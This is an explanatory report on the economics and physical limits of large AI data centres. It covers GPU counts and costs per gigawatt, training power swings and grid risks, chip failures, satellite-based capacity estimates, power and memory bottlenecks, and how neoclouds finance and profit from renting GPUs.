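### What a gigawatt holds and costs

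SemiAnalysis estimates that 50 megawatts can power about 24,000 GB300 GPUs. At that ratio, a gigawatt would power 480,000 of them, in about 6,700 racks. The ratio at Abilene is nearly the same. When the last two buildings there opened, Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* recorded another 100,800 GPUs and 206 megawatts, or 489,000 GPUs per gigawatt.

Nvidia's product names make it easy to miscount GPUs by a factor of two. A "GB200" is strictly a module with two GPUs, but people who report "50,000 GB200s" usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

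Epoch AI counts the 110,000 GB300s at Colossus 2 as 278,000 H100e, so each does the work of about 2.5 H100s. The conversion for a full gigawatt is then:

480,000 GPUs × 2.53 ≈ 1.2 million H100e

A gigawatt of Trainium2 would contain far more chips, about 1.25 million, but less computing capacity.

A data centre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, according to Epoch AI. Servers and network equipment account for $26 billion. The other $12 billion pays for land, buildings, cooling, electrical equipment and utility works, which Epoch AI doesn't price separately. Divided among 480,000 GPUs, that is $54,000 each for the GPU and its share of the server and network equipment, and $25,000 each for the rest.

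The older estimate, from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), was $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, which excludes network switches and management machines. Dividing by 1.14 converts this to $38.6 billion per gigawatt of IT power, almost the same as the new estimate, so the cost did not fall sharply within the year. Epoch AI also gives about $30 billion per gigawatt of facility power. All three figures imply roughly the same cost for a similar site, and differ because each uses a different measure of power.

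The estimate is an average and is a poor guide to the cost of any one site. Epoch AI applies the same cost per watt to all types of chip. Its figure of $39.3 billion for New Carlisle is probably too high, because the site uses Trainium chips, which are cheaper than Nvidia's.

### Three networks

Chips in a large site exchange data over networks that get slower with distance. Inside a GB300 rack, Nvidia's NVLink connects all 72 GPUs over copper cables, and each GPU can send about 900 gigabytes a second to the others. This is fast enough for several GPUs to share a single matrix multiplication, even though they have to combine their partial results many times in each step.

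Optical fibre and layers of switches connect the racks across the site. Each GB300 can send about 100 gigabytes a second over this network, a ninth of what it can send within its rack. Engineers therefore try to divide a training job so that the heaviest traffic stays within racks and the site network carries data that the chips need less often, such as the parameter adjustments they combine at the end of a step.

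Links between sites have even less capacity per chip than links within a site, because long-distance fibre is expensive. Signals also take about half a millisecond to travel 100 kilometres. Companies can still run a job across sites if the chips exchange data rarely enough. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025) mentions training jobs that span several data centres on the same grid.

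### Training in step

A training run repeats the same step many thousands of times. Each GPU first runs its share of the data through the model and calculates how it would adjust the parameters. The GPUs then average their adjustments over the network, so that every copy of the model changes in the same way. No GPU can begin the next step until the slowest one has sent its results and the averaging is finished. If 99,999 GPUs take 2 seconds and one takes 2.2, the step takes 2.2 seconds for all of them.

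Delays that are very rare on any one chip become common in a large job. Suppose each chip has a one-in-100,000 chance of a delay in any step, independently of the others. In a job with 1,000 chips, about 1% of steps will have a delay. With 100,000 chips, the share is 1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^100,000, or about 63%.

Engineers could let the chips carry on without waiting for one another, but Choukse and colleagues cite evidence that this asynchronous training can make the model less accurate or be less likely to settle on a good result.

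### Why the power swings

Because the GPUs work in step, their power use rises and falls together. A GPU draws close to its maximum power while it calculates and close to its idle power while it communicates. These swings don't average out in a single training job as they would across thousands of separate small jobs. Choukse and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, measured the power of a large job on H100s and found that the swings were concentrated at frequencies between 0.2 and 3 cycles a second. In the largest jobs, the swings can reach tens or hundreds of megawatts.

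Power stations can't follow changes this fast. Generators take between one and 90 minutes to respond to a sudden rise in demand, according to NVIDIA. The larger worry is resonance, in which small regular pushes build up a large oscillation, as on a playground swing. Choukse and colleagues list three ranges of frequency to avoid:

- Below about 1 cycle a second, power can slosh back and forth along the long lines that connect parts of a grid.
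- Between about 1 and 2.5 cycles, generators in the same plant or in neighbouring plants can oscillate against each other.
- From about 7 to over 100 cycles, the shaft of a steam turbine can twist back and forth until the metal tires or breaks.

The measured swings overlap mainly with the two lower frequency ranges. Shaft damage, the most alarming danger, starts at a higher frequency than the one where most of the energy was. A sharp-edged wave also contains multiples of its basic frequency, so there is some risk to shafts, but the paper's data suggest it is less immediate than the risk of trouble on long power lines. In January 2019, for example, a faulty generating unit in Florida swung by about 200 megawatts and set off an oscillation that ended only after operators took the unit out of service. The oscillation caused no serious disruption, but a training job at a gigawatt site could swing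 by more than 200 megawatts.

Utilities may therefore limit how fast a site's demand can change, how much it can vary over short periods and how much of that variation can occur at dangerous frequencies. Choukse and colleagues compare three ways to meet these limits.

One is software that gives a GPU pointless multiplications to do whenever its real work drops off. The researchers' version, Firefly, could raise the power to the chip's maximum, and it slowed training by less than 5%. But it wastes energy and requires close cooperation between the cloud company and its customer, and a fault in the filler work can crash the real job.

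Nvidia also builds power smoothing into the GB200. The operator sets a minimum power, at most 90% of the chip's rated maximum, and the chip burns extra energy to stay above it. In a simulation based on the H100 job, this setting increased total energy use by 10.5%. For a job that averages 500 megawatts, that would add more than 50 megawatts, half the IT power of a building at Abilene. The feature also doesn't smooth power enough for strict utilities. A GPU can briefly exceed its rated power by 10%, so its draw can still range from 90% to 110% of its rated power. A 100-megawatt job could therefore vary by 20 megawatts, which is too much if the utility allows only 10.

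Batteries or capacitors in each rack avoid the waste by charging while the GPUs communicate and discharging while they calculate. They cost more, however, and demand rises or falls for longer when a job starts or ends, so covering those periods would take a very large amount of storage. Choukse and colleagues recommend storage for the regular swings and smoothing on the GPU for starts and stops, but they tested the storage only in simulation.

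Sources disagree about how long Nvidia's built-in smoothing lasts. Choukse and colleagues call its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, though they acknowledge that heavy use shortens it. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts it at one to two years, depending on use, and says Oracle adopted a software method that it could deploy on its existing machines. Nvidia employees co-wrote the more favourable account and Oracle was presenting its own alternative, so experience over the next few years will be better evidence than either.

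### When chips fail

Because the GPUs work in step, one broken part can stop the whole job. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, or one every 3.1 hours. That is about one interruption per 50,000 GPU-hours. At the same rate per GPU, a single job on 480,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 6 minutes.

Engineers limit the damage by saving checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current parameters, at intervals. After a failure, the job restarts from the last checkpoint and repeats the work done since then. With a checkpoint every 10 minutes, Llama 3's training run would have lost about 5 minutes of work every three hours, or under 3%. If failures came every 6 minutes on average, about four in five attempts to reach the next checkpoint would fail.

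The time lost to failures also depends on how long a restart takes. If failures occur at random at a steady average rate, the share of time available for training is e^(−R/M), where R is the length of a restart and M is the average time between failures. With a 10-minute restart, the share would be 95% at Llama 3's failure rate and 20% at one failure every 6 minutes. At the higher failure rate, cutting the restart to one minute would raise the share to 85%.

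To restart a job quickly after a failure, an operator can keep spare servers ready, so that the job continues on a replacement while technicians repair the broken machine. These spares sit idle most of the time. For example, a company that runs a job on 64 GPUs in each rack and holds back eight gives up 11% of its capacity. The operator can also let the other chips keep working without the failed group and bring that group back in later.

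The 6-minute figure is best read as a worst case based on 2024 hardware and software. Some of Meta's interruptions came from software bugs, which don't multiply with the number of chips the way broken parts do. Newer chips may fail more or less often than the H100s Meta used. Few companies would use a whole gigawatt for a single job. When a chip fails while serving users, only the requests on that server have to restart.

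### Estimating a site's capacity from outside

Companies seldom publish detailed figures for their sites, so most of the numbers above come from people looking at them from a distance. From above, cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and a substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. Cooling is the most useful of these, as it was for Cottier and Bye at Huawei's campus. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of each cooling unit from its type, its size and the number and diameter of its fans, using the specifications of hundreds of products. It then calculates:

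IT power = number of cooling units × capacity of each ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead exists because the units also remove heat from power supplies and lights. Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers at one Google building in Omaha, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated their total cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The towers' water flow listed in a permit, 144,480 gallons a minute, converts to about 212 megawatts.

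Most estimates are not this close. According to product specifications, a unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction. The predictions fell between 77% and 118% of other available figures, but this range somewhat understates the model's error because Epoch AI had used the same figures to adjust the model. A better guide is that most of Epoch AI's IT power estimates are correct to within a factor of 1.4. For New Carlisle, that would mean a range of about 740 to 1,450 megawatts.

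Permits for backup diesel generators provide a separate check on a site's power demand. The generators pollute the air, so companies need permission to install them and must state how many there will be and how powerful each one is. Their total capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but it is becoming a worse guide to the largest sites, which may have much less backup than they need to run at full power, or none, as with Meta's tents. Permits also describe plans, which may change.

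Abilene is the best-documented of the four sites. Epoch AI has six sources for the power of each building, with estimates from 139 to 190 megawatts, and chose 147. In September 2026, Oracle told investors that six of the eight buildings were ready and had 618 megawatts in total. That averages 103 megawatts per building, the same IT power figure that Crusoe had reported.

New Carlisle is much harder to measure because it has no outdoor cooling units to count. Epoch AI relies on permits, a chip count given by Amazon's cloud chief and the appearance of the buildings. It assumed that the last two buildings would open about five months after their roofs were complete, then added four months because the equipment around them was unfinished. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI listed New Carlisle as the first to reach a gigawatt, while SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth.

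Satellite images can also show equipment that is not yet switched on, which seems to have misled Epoch AI about Prometheus. It first estimated that the site had about 760,000 H100e in May 2026, which would have made it the largest in the world. Its newer timeline gives 419,000 for that month, so New Carlisle was the largest, with 686,000. The tents at Prometheus looked complete by May but had no power. In August, infrared drone video showed hot roof vents on four of six tents in one group, and about 69% of the neighbouring power plant's turbine capacity in operation. Epoch AI counted the four tents as running only after these two observations, which agree well. For its present figure of 770,000, it still assumes that both gas plants were fully working by the end of November, as scheduled in planning documents.

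Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. Epoch AI once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Estimates of computing capacity can also be wrong because they assume the wrong chips. In November 2026, Epoch AI cut its estimate for Huawei's Wuhu data centre from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e after changing its view of which chips were there, but its estimate of the site's power hardly changed.

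Even so, the method is accurate enough to catch large exaggerations. When Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, a satellite image from Epoch AI showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts, according to 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Even multiplied by 1.4, that figure is far below a gigawatt. Epoch AI's estimate for the site did not pass a gigawatt until November 2026.

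## What delays new capacity

To run an accelerator, a company needs the chip, its memory, a building, cooling and electricity. Nearly all of these were hard to get in 2026, but usually only one limits how much can run at any one site. Economists call that input the binding constraint, meaning that a little more of it would raise capacity now.

Suppose a company has enough chips to use 80 megawatts, a power supply of 100 megawatts, and a finished building that can hold 120 megawatts of computers. It can run only 80 megawatts of computers. Another 10 megawatts' worth of chips would raise that to 90, but more power would not raise it. Chips are the binding constraint until the company has 100 megawatts' worth, after which power becomes the constraint.

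The same company may have paid double the usual price for its transformers and waited two and a half years for them, but now that they are installed, one more would sit unused. A long wait is therefore weak evidence that an input is limiting growth. Growth depends on how much suppliers deliver each year, and the wait only determines how early a buyer has to order. If factories deliver 20 gigawatts' worth of transformers a year, each after a three-year wait, the industry can still add 20 gigawatts a year. The wait mainly hurts companies that now want to grow faster than they planned three years ago.

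The main constraint on new capacity can differ from site to site. But a company that has chips and no power can install the chips in someone else's building, so large stocks of idle chips and unused power shouldn't exist at the same time for long. Some chips and power can still sit unused because of contracts, or because a building can't cool the newest racks.

### Getting the power

Developers can build a large data centre in 18 to 36 months, but the transmission lines to supply it take five to ten years to plan, permit and switch on (Quartz, 2026). Worldwide, more than 2,500 gigawatts of projects are stuck in queues for a grid connection, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*.

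The queues for grid connections overstate the shortage. The 2,500 gigawatts waiting worldwide include wind farms, solar farms and batteries, and many of the projects will never go ahead. In Texas, the queue of large electricity users, mostly data centres, passed 230 gigawatts in January 2026, although the state has never used more than about 85 gigawatts at once. The IEA estimates that better use of existing lines and more flexible rules could let up to 1,600 of the 2,500 gigawatts waiting worldwide connect in the near term. Under a flexible connection, a data centre might agree to draw less power in the few hours when demand peaks.

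A lack of power probably limited capacity at Meta's Prometheus site in the summer of 2026, when tents that had looked complete in May still lacked electricity. More power in May would have raised capacity straight away, unless the tents were also short of chips.

Equipment for on-site gas power, the usual way around a slow grid connection, is also scarce. Orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. Quartz reported in 2026 that the wait for a turbine was as long as seven years and that some data centres were using refurbished jet engines instead. The average wait was 128 weeks for large power transformers and 144 weeks for generator step-up transformers, which raise a power plant's output to the voltage of the grid.

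On-site plants also need spare generators, because they can't draw on the grid when a generator breaks down. The IEA calculates that a data centre with its own plant needs 30% to 70% more generating capacity than its demand. By June 2026, American developers had planned 47 gigawatts of on-site gas power, but only about a fifth of the projects had begun clearing land or building, according to *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026). The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power to be running data centres worldwide by 2030, and doubts that building on-site is faster for the industry as a whole. It has been faster for some companies that got their turbines early, but a company ordering now may be better off waiting for the grid.

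### How long the largest sites took

In November 2025, Epoch AI reported that the large American sites it tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to a gigawatt of facility power. Several of those times were projections, including the one-year figure, which was xAI's own target for Colossus 2. Later estimates show how four of the projections turned out:

| Site | Projected date for 1 GW | Facility power in later estimates |
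|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 0.7 GW at the end of 2025, 1.0 GW in May 2026 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 1.3 GW in July 2026 |
| Prometheus | May 2026 | 0.8 GW in November 2026 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 0.9 GW in September 2026, 1.2 GW in November |

Delays of a few months seem to have been normal. Prometheus was at least six months late, and Abilene about two months or more. The figures for New Carlisle and Colossus 2 are the roughest, because they assume that power grew in step with computing capacity. xAI bought the Colossus 2 building in March 2025, so that site, the fastest, took at most 16 months.

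These times leave out part of the delay. Epoch AI counts from when land clearing or construction becomes visible, or when a permit shows that it has begun. A developer may have spent years before that securing land and a power supply. The sample also includes only projects that got far enough to be worth tracking, so it misses any that stalled because they couldn't get electricity.

xAI built Colossus 2 quickly partly because it started with an existing warehouse of about a million square feet. Using a power plant across the state border also let the company sidestep permitting rules, according to CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World*. The site had 200 megawatts running within six months. Comparable projects by Oracle, Crusoe and OpenAI took about 15 months, according to SemiAnalysis figures in Bisnow's *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center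 Hub At Record Speed*.

At the time, SemiAnalysis thought Colossus 2 could reach a gigawatt three months later, but it took longer, possibly as much as ten months. Data Center Frontier's *xAI's AI Factories* describes power infrastructure at xAI's sites as lagging behind the computing. A wait for power also delayed Meta's tents.

Constructing the building rarely delays a site. A finished building with power is much harder to get than one without. Epoch AI usually allows five months between a finished roof and first operation, to install the racks and connect the network.

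### Chips and the memory shortage

The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes most of the advanced AI chips. After TSMC makes a processor, a packaging plant joins it to stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Packaging capacity limited the supply of AI chips in 2025, and Kauf still listed it as a bottleneck in June 2026. SemiAnalysis also reports tight capacity on N3, one of TSMC's most advanced manufacturing processes.

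In early spring 2026, customers wanting a new cluster of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the GB200 and GB300, had to wait until June or July, according to SemiAnalysis. That wait was about three months, compared with two and a half years for an electrical transformer. But chips could still have been the tighter constraint, because the amount delivered each year matters more than the wait.

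Memory became the most visible problem in chip supply. High-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much factory capacity per gigabyte as ordinary memory, so making more of it leaves much less capacity for other kinds. AI servers also use a lot of ordinary memory. SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types in the first quarter of 2026 were heading for about four times their level of a year earlier for LPDDR5 and about five times for DDR5.

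Server manufacturers raised the prices of AI servers by considerably more than the increase in the cost of parts, to protect their profit margins. This reduced data centre operators' expected returns, and SemiAnalysis says some operators delayed or abandoned deployments.

A modest rise in costs can make new capacity unprofitable. Suppose a GPU and its share of the server and building cost $50,000, and the GPU earns $15,000 a year, after running costs, for five years. The return is about 15% a year. If the cost rises by a fifth to $60,000, the return falls to about 8%, which may be less than the interest rate on the loan that paid for it.

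Limited memory supply held those operators back, even though they could have bought the memory they needed. If more had been available, servers would have been cheaper and some of the abandoned projects would have gone ahead. SemiAnalysis doesn't say how many operators held back or how much capacity they gave up, so the size of the effect is unknown. Companies willing to pay more may have bought the servers from the cancelled orders, in which case the total loss of capacity was smaller.

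AI companies can also outbid other buyers of memory. The research firm IDC says supply agreements and locked-in AI orders now take about half of available memory capacity, according to Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). AI companies could get some of the rest by paying a high enough price. But high-bandwidth memory needs its own production lines, and a new memory factory takes about two years to open. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027.

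Analysts estimated in early 2026 that the supply of this memory could support at most about 25 gigawatts of new AI servers a year. Chip sales seem close to that limit. If companies buy about 30 million H100e in 2026, as the recent trend suggests, and a gigawatt powers about 1.2 million of them, the new chips will need about 25 gigawatts of IT power.

### The International Energy Agency's outlook

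The IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, projects that data centres will use about 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). They used 485 terawatt-hours in 2025. Their average power use would therefore rise from 55 gigawatts to about 114. These figures include data centres that do no AI work.

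Much of the strain would come from a few very large projects. The outlook counts 93 "AI factories" with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts (Morales, *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, 2026). That is roughly the peak electricity demand of the United Kingdom. In some of the main growth markets, planned data centres would together need more power than the whole area now uses at its peak, according to the Chinese financial site Eastmoney (*国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负*, 2026). Data centres' CO₂ emissions would rise 70% by 2030, more slowly than their electricity use (Kitson, *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, 2026).

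Doubling in five years is slow by the standards of AI computing. Electricity use at AI-focused data centres grew 50% in 2025, and an earlier 2026 IEA projection had it tripling between 2025 and 2030, or growing about 25% a year. If computing per watt keeps improving by 1.4 times a year, as it has at the record sites, 25% more electricity a year would allow computing capacity to grow about 1.75 times a year, compared with 2.6 times in the most recent annual figure.

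The IEA cites bottlenecks as a reason to doubt faster growth before 2030, despite booming investment. But its model starts from forecasts of how many servers manufacturers will ship, so its projection isn't independent evidence that electricity is the bottleneck.

### Local opposition

Residents can also stop a project. On 3 November 2026, Americans in 10 states voted on 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Voters decided against data centres in 40 of them, according to Stanciuc's *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (2026). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota. Mahoney's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026) reports that voters elsewhere either banned construction or halted all planned projects in their municipalities.

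Electricity bills were among the main complaints. Jamil Davis, who organises voters in northern Florida, told Mahoney that utility bills and data centres came up at almost every door. Opponents also object to water use and air pollution, and Mahoney reports that data centres are more likely to be in communities of colour. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds land use and local control. In Malaysia, residents of Johor protested in February over data centres' water use, according to Eco-Business' *AI’s energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions*.

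Developers respond to complaints about water use with closed cooling loops. On electricity bills, the best case for data centres comes from the IEA, an intergovernmental body, which argues that a large, steady customer can lower prices by sharing the grid's fixed costs. For example, a grid that costs $1 billion a year and delivers 10 terawatt-hours has to charge 10 cents per kilowatt-hour to cover its costs. If a data centre buys another 2 terawatt-hours and the grid needs no new equipment, the charge falls to 8.3 cents. If serving the data centre adds $400 million a year to the grid's costs, the charge rises to 11.7 cents.

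The IEA accepts that data centres are especially likely to need new power plants and lines. Quartz reports that in PJM, the electricity market that stretches from Illinois to North Carolina, data centres added an estimated $9.3 billion to what customers pay power plants to be available in 2025–26. By the same estimates, the rise in the average household bill was $18 a month in western Maryland and $16 in Ohio. Residents there have good reason to complain, though regulators can change who pays. In November 2025, Virginia approved a rule that makes very large customers pay for at least 85% of the transmission and distribution capacity they contract for, even if they use less.

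The votes probably did little to limit capacity in 2026, because a local ban on new projects doesn't close a running site and a developer can look for another town. They matter more for capacity due in 2028 or later. A statewide ban would be harder to avoid. Texas has more room than most states for large sites. Its newly elected governor, Gina Hinojosa, called during the campaign for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

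### Whether power or chips bind

Morales concludes from the IEA's outlook that power grids, rather than AI chips, are the bottleneck. Epoch AI called power "a key constraint" in 2025. SemiAnalysis puts more weight on chips. Its list of what would determine GPU rental prices after March 2026 included the shortage of advanced chips and memory but not electricity. The IEA's November outlook names both chip packaging and memory and grid connections and power equipment as limits, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026).

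The most direct way to tell whether power or chips are the main constraint would be to count the unused chips in warehouses and the powered buildings without chips, but nobody publishes such a count. The time between a chip's delivery and its first use is a partial substitute, since it should lengthen when power is short. CoreWeave's shorter delays in 2025 suggest that power was not getting scarcer for the company, but this is only one case, and it may have timed its chip orders better.

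Continued demand for old chips suggests that new chips were scarcer than power in early 2026. A megawatt of IT power can run roughly 820 H100s, while the newer chips at Abilene provide about 1,240 H100e per megawatt. An operator short of power but able to buy chips could therefore get about 50% more computing by replacing its H100s. Instead, SemiAnalysis reports that some customers renewed H100 contracts in early 2026 for as long as four years. However, some older buildings can't cool the newer racks, so a swap isn't always possible.

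Annual totals, however, suggest that a shortage of power could delay the use of some chips. The chips sold in 2026 would need 25 gigawatts of IT power, which would require about 33 gigawatts of facility power. According to Quartz, 451 Research forecast that American data centres would draw only 14 gigawatts more from the grid in 2026 than in 2025. Sites abroad and on-site gas would have to supply the other 19 gigawatts, or some chips would go unused until more power was available. These figures are rough, and the forecast covers demand rather than available power, so the gap could be much smaller.

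Prices would help to show whether power or chips are limiting new capacity. A power shortage should raise rents for buildings with electricity and leave chip suppliers struggling to find customers who can use their products, while a chip shortage should raise chip prices and leave powered buildings empty. According to SemiAnalysis, the prices of memory, data centre space and gas turbines all rose together in early 2026, which fits a surge in demand for all inputs.

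Memory probably limited the industry as a whole in early 2026, while power held back particular sites such as Prometheus. Power is more likely to be the main limit by 2028 or 2029. Memory factories started in 2026 should be open by then, but a turbine ordered that year could still be several years from delivery, and a new transmission line might not be finished until the 2030s.

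## What a neocloud is and how it makes money

A neocloud is a company whose main business is renting out AI accelerators. Unlike a hyperscaler, it has no large, older cloud business. It buys the chips, mostly with borrowed money, installs them in a data centre that it owns or leases, and keeps them running. It charges customers by the GPU-hour or under term contracts. Many companies would rather rent working chips than find the chips, power and building themselves.

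Several other kinds of company also earn money from AI chips:

| Kind of company | What the customer rents | Who usually owns the chips | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neocloud | Working accelerators | The neocloud | CoreWeave |
| Hyperscaler | Accelerators, along with storage, databases and many other services | The hyperscaler | Amazon |
| Data-centre landlord | Space, power and cooling | The tenant | Digital Realty |
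| Former bitcoin miner that hosts chips | Space and power at an old mining site | The tenant | TeraWulf |
| Marketplace | Other people's spare GPUs | Many separate owners | Vast.ai |

The main difference is who loses money when GPU rents fall. A landlord collects the same rent for its building whatever an H100 earns, as long as the tenant can pay. A marketplace takes a commission on each rental, so its income falls, but it has no loan to repay on the chips. A neocloud has already bought the chips and still owes its lenders. A hyperscaler also bears this risk on its GPUs, but profits from its other businesses can absorb a loss.

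Bitcoin miners have large grid connections, which AI companies badly want. A miner can act as a landlord and rent its site to a company that supplies its own chips. It becomes a neocloud if it buys GPUs and rents them out, as the Australian company IREN has done for Microsoft.

A neocloud can also be a tenant. CoreWeave leases many of its buildings, and in early 2026 it signed more leases, which will cost $8.8 billion in total, according to *CoreWeave SEC Filings, Annotated*, which reproduces passages from the company's annual report.

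### Oracle, Fluidstack and SpaceX

Oracle owns the chips at Abilene and rents them to OpenAI, as a neocloud would. But it counts as a hyperscaler because it has sold database software since the 1970s and runs a general cloud for many other businesses. If most of its revenue came from renting chips to OpenAI, its finances would look more like CoreWeave's than Amazon's, even if it were still called a hyperscaler.

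Fluidstack started in 2017 as a marketplace for idle computers and later moved to building and running large clusters for AI labs. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan to build American data centres with it. Fluidstack acts as a neocloud when it supplies the accelerators itself. If a lab brings its own and pays Fluidstack to run the site, Fluidstack is a contractor, and the lab bears the risk that the accelerators lose value.

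SpaceX's xAI division rents all of its Colossus 1 site to Anthropic, which for Anthropic is much like renting from CoreWeave. But SpaceX isn't a neocloud, because it earns most of its money from rockets and satellite internet and built Colossus 1 for its own AI lab. Colossus 1 has about a sixth of the computing capacity at SpaceX's two Colossus sites, which together equal 1.75 million H100s. SpaceX has also agreed to rent 110,000 GPUs to Google. If each does the work of 2.5 H100s, they would add about another sixth and bring the rented share to roughly a third, not counting the part of Colossus 2 that Anthropic rents. If that share rose much above half, the AI division alone would be hard to tell from a neocloud.

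### Where the companies came from

Three of the best-known neoclouds grew out of cryptocurrency mining. Former commodity traders founded CoreWeave in 2017 to mine Ethereum with GPUs, and began renting the GPUs out when mining became less attractive. Crusoe started in 2018 by mining bitcoin at oil wells, with electricity from natural gas that the wells would otherwise have burned off. Nscale, a British company, split from the mining business Arkon Energy in 2024. Bitcoin-mining chips can do nothing else, so Crusoe and Nscale brought experience with power and sites to AI, while CoreWeave also had GPUs. Lambda began in 2012 with face-recognition software, then sold computers to AI researchers before it opened a cloud. Nebius is what remained of the Russian internet company Yandex after its Dutch parent sold the Russian business. Morningstar's *Nebius Group NV* traces the split to the sanctions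 that followed the invasion of Ukraine.

### Why hyperscalers and labs rent from them

Microsoft agreed in September 2025 to pay Nebius $17 billion over several years, even though it can borrow far more cheaply than a neocloud and so should be able to own the same GPU for less. Two months later, Meta signed a five-year contract with Nebius worth about $3 billion, according to Nebius (2025).

Hyperscalers rent from neoclouds mainly to save time. A neocloud that already has power and chips can provide capacity months or years before a new site would open. Renting also lets a hyperscaler leave when the contract ends, whereas a data centre it built itself would last for decades. If the hyperscaler leaves, the neocloud has to find another customer for the old chips.

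Labs also rent because they can't easily borrow enough to buy the computing capacity they use. Renting replaces a purchase of billions of dollars with regular payments that a lab can make from revenue or money it has raised.

These reasons are strongest when capacity is scarce. In August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, called near-term capacity "effectively sold out" (Gerut, 2026, *CoreWeave CEO Michael Intrator cites ‘sold out’ capacity*). If chips and power became plentiful, a hyperscaler would have less reason to pay for a neocloud's more expensive loans on top of the cost of the chips.

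### What one H100 earns

A neocloud's economics can be worked out for a single GPU. Suppose the company spends $35,000 to buy and install an H100, including its share of the server and network. The other assumptions below are also round numbers, chosen to be plausible for an American site.

- **Electricity:** A megawatt of IT power runs about 820 H100s, so each needs 1.22 kilowatts. Cooling and losses raise that to about 1.6. At full load and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity costs about $1,100.
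- **Space:** A landlord who charges $130 a month per kilowatt of IT power collects about $1,900 a year.
- **Staff, repairs and software:** $1,000 a year.
- **Loan:** The neocloud borrows the full $35,000 at 9% and repays it in equal yearly instalments over five years. Each instalment is 35,000 × 0.09 ÷ (1 − 1.09^−5), or about $9,000.

The GPU therefore costs $13,000 a year, including $4,000 in running costs. A year has 8,760 hours, so the neocloud breaks even at $1.48 an hour if a customer pays for every hour.

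According to SemiAnalysis, renting an H100 on a one-year contract cost about $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. At full use, a GPU rented at $1.70 brings in $14,892 a year, which leaves a profit of about $1,900. At $2.35, it brings in $20,586 and the profit is about $7,600, four times as much.

The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were:

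| Assumption | Yearly profit at $1.70 | Yearly profit at $2.35 |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $1,900 | $7,600 |
| Electricity costs twice as much | $800 | $6,500 |
| Interest is 15% | $500 | $6,100 |
| The GPU costs 20% more to buy and install | $100 | $5,800 |
| Customers pay for only 80% of the hours | −$1,100 | $3,500 |
| The GPU lasts three years instead of five | −$2,900 | $2,800 |

The hourly price matters most. At $2.35, the neocloud makes money in every row, but at $1.70 it loses money once a fifth of the hours go unsold. The next most important assumption is how many years the GPU keeps earning. Doubling the electricity price reduces profit by only $1,100.

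Price and years in service also depend on each other, because an old chip may rent for less. Suppose the first customer signs for three years at $1.70 an hour. When the contract ends, the neocloud still owes about $9,600 and needs $1.08 an hour in years four and five to break even. If the first contract was at $2.35, the neocloud has repaid the loan with about $9,000 left over, and any price above 46 cents an hour adds to its profit. A higher price in the first contract therefore leaves the neocloud less exposed to a later fall in rents.

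Take-or-pay terms remove most of the risk of unsold hours while a contract lasts. CoreWeave's committed contracts typically run one to six years and provided 98% of its revenue in 2025, up from 88% in 2023. Management partly credited short-term contracts for better margins in the third quarter of 2026, so the share may have fallen since 2025.

### Loans against contracts and chips

A neocloud can't wait for five years of rent before it buys the next GPU, so it borrows against the contract. In a typical CoreWeave deal:

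1. A customer signs a take-or-pay contract.
2. CoreWeave sets up a subsidiary to hold the contract and the GPUs.
3. Lenders pay out a loan to the subsidiary in stages as the equipment arrives. Their security includes the GPUs, the contract and the shares of the subsidiary.
4. The customer's payments go into the subsidiary's own account. They cover running costs and fees, then interest and principal, and CoreWeave itself gets what is left.

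If CoreWeave went bankrupt, these lenders could take the GPUs and the income from the contract without sharing them with its other creditors.

Such loans have become much cheaper. CoreWeave's first, from July 2023, had an effective interest rate of 15%, and its second, from 2024, about 10%. In March 2026, it took out a loan of up to $8.5 billion at either a fixed rate of about 5.9% or a floating rate 2.25 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight loans in dollars. Moody's rated that loan A3, well inside investment grade, the range for borrowers unlikely to default. For the H100 in the example, cutting the interest rate from 15% to 5.9% would save about $2,200 a year, or 25 cents an hour.

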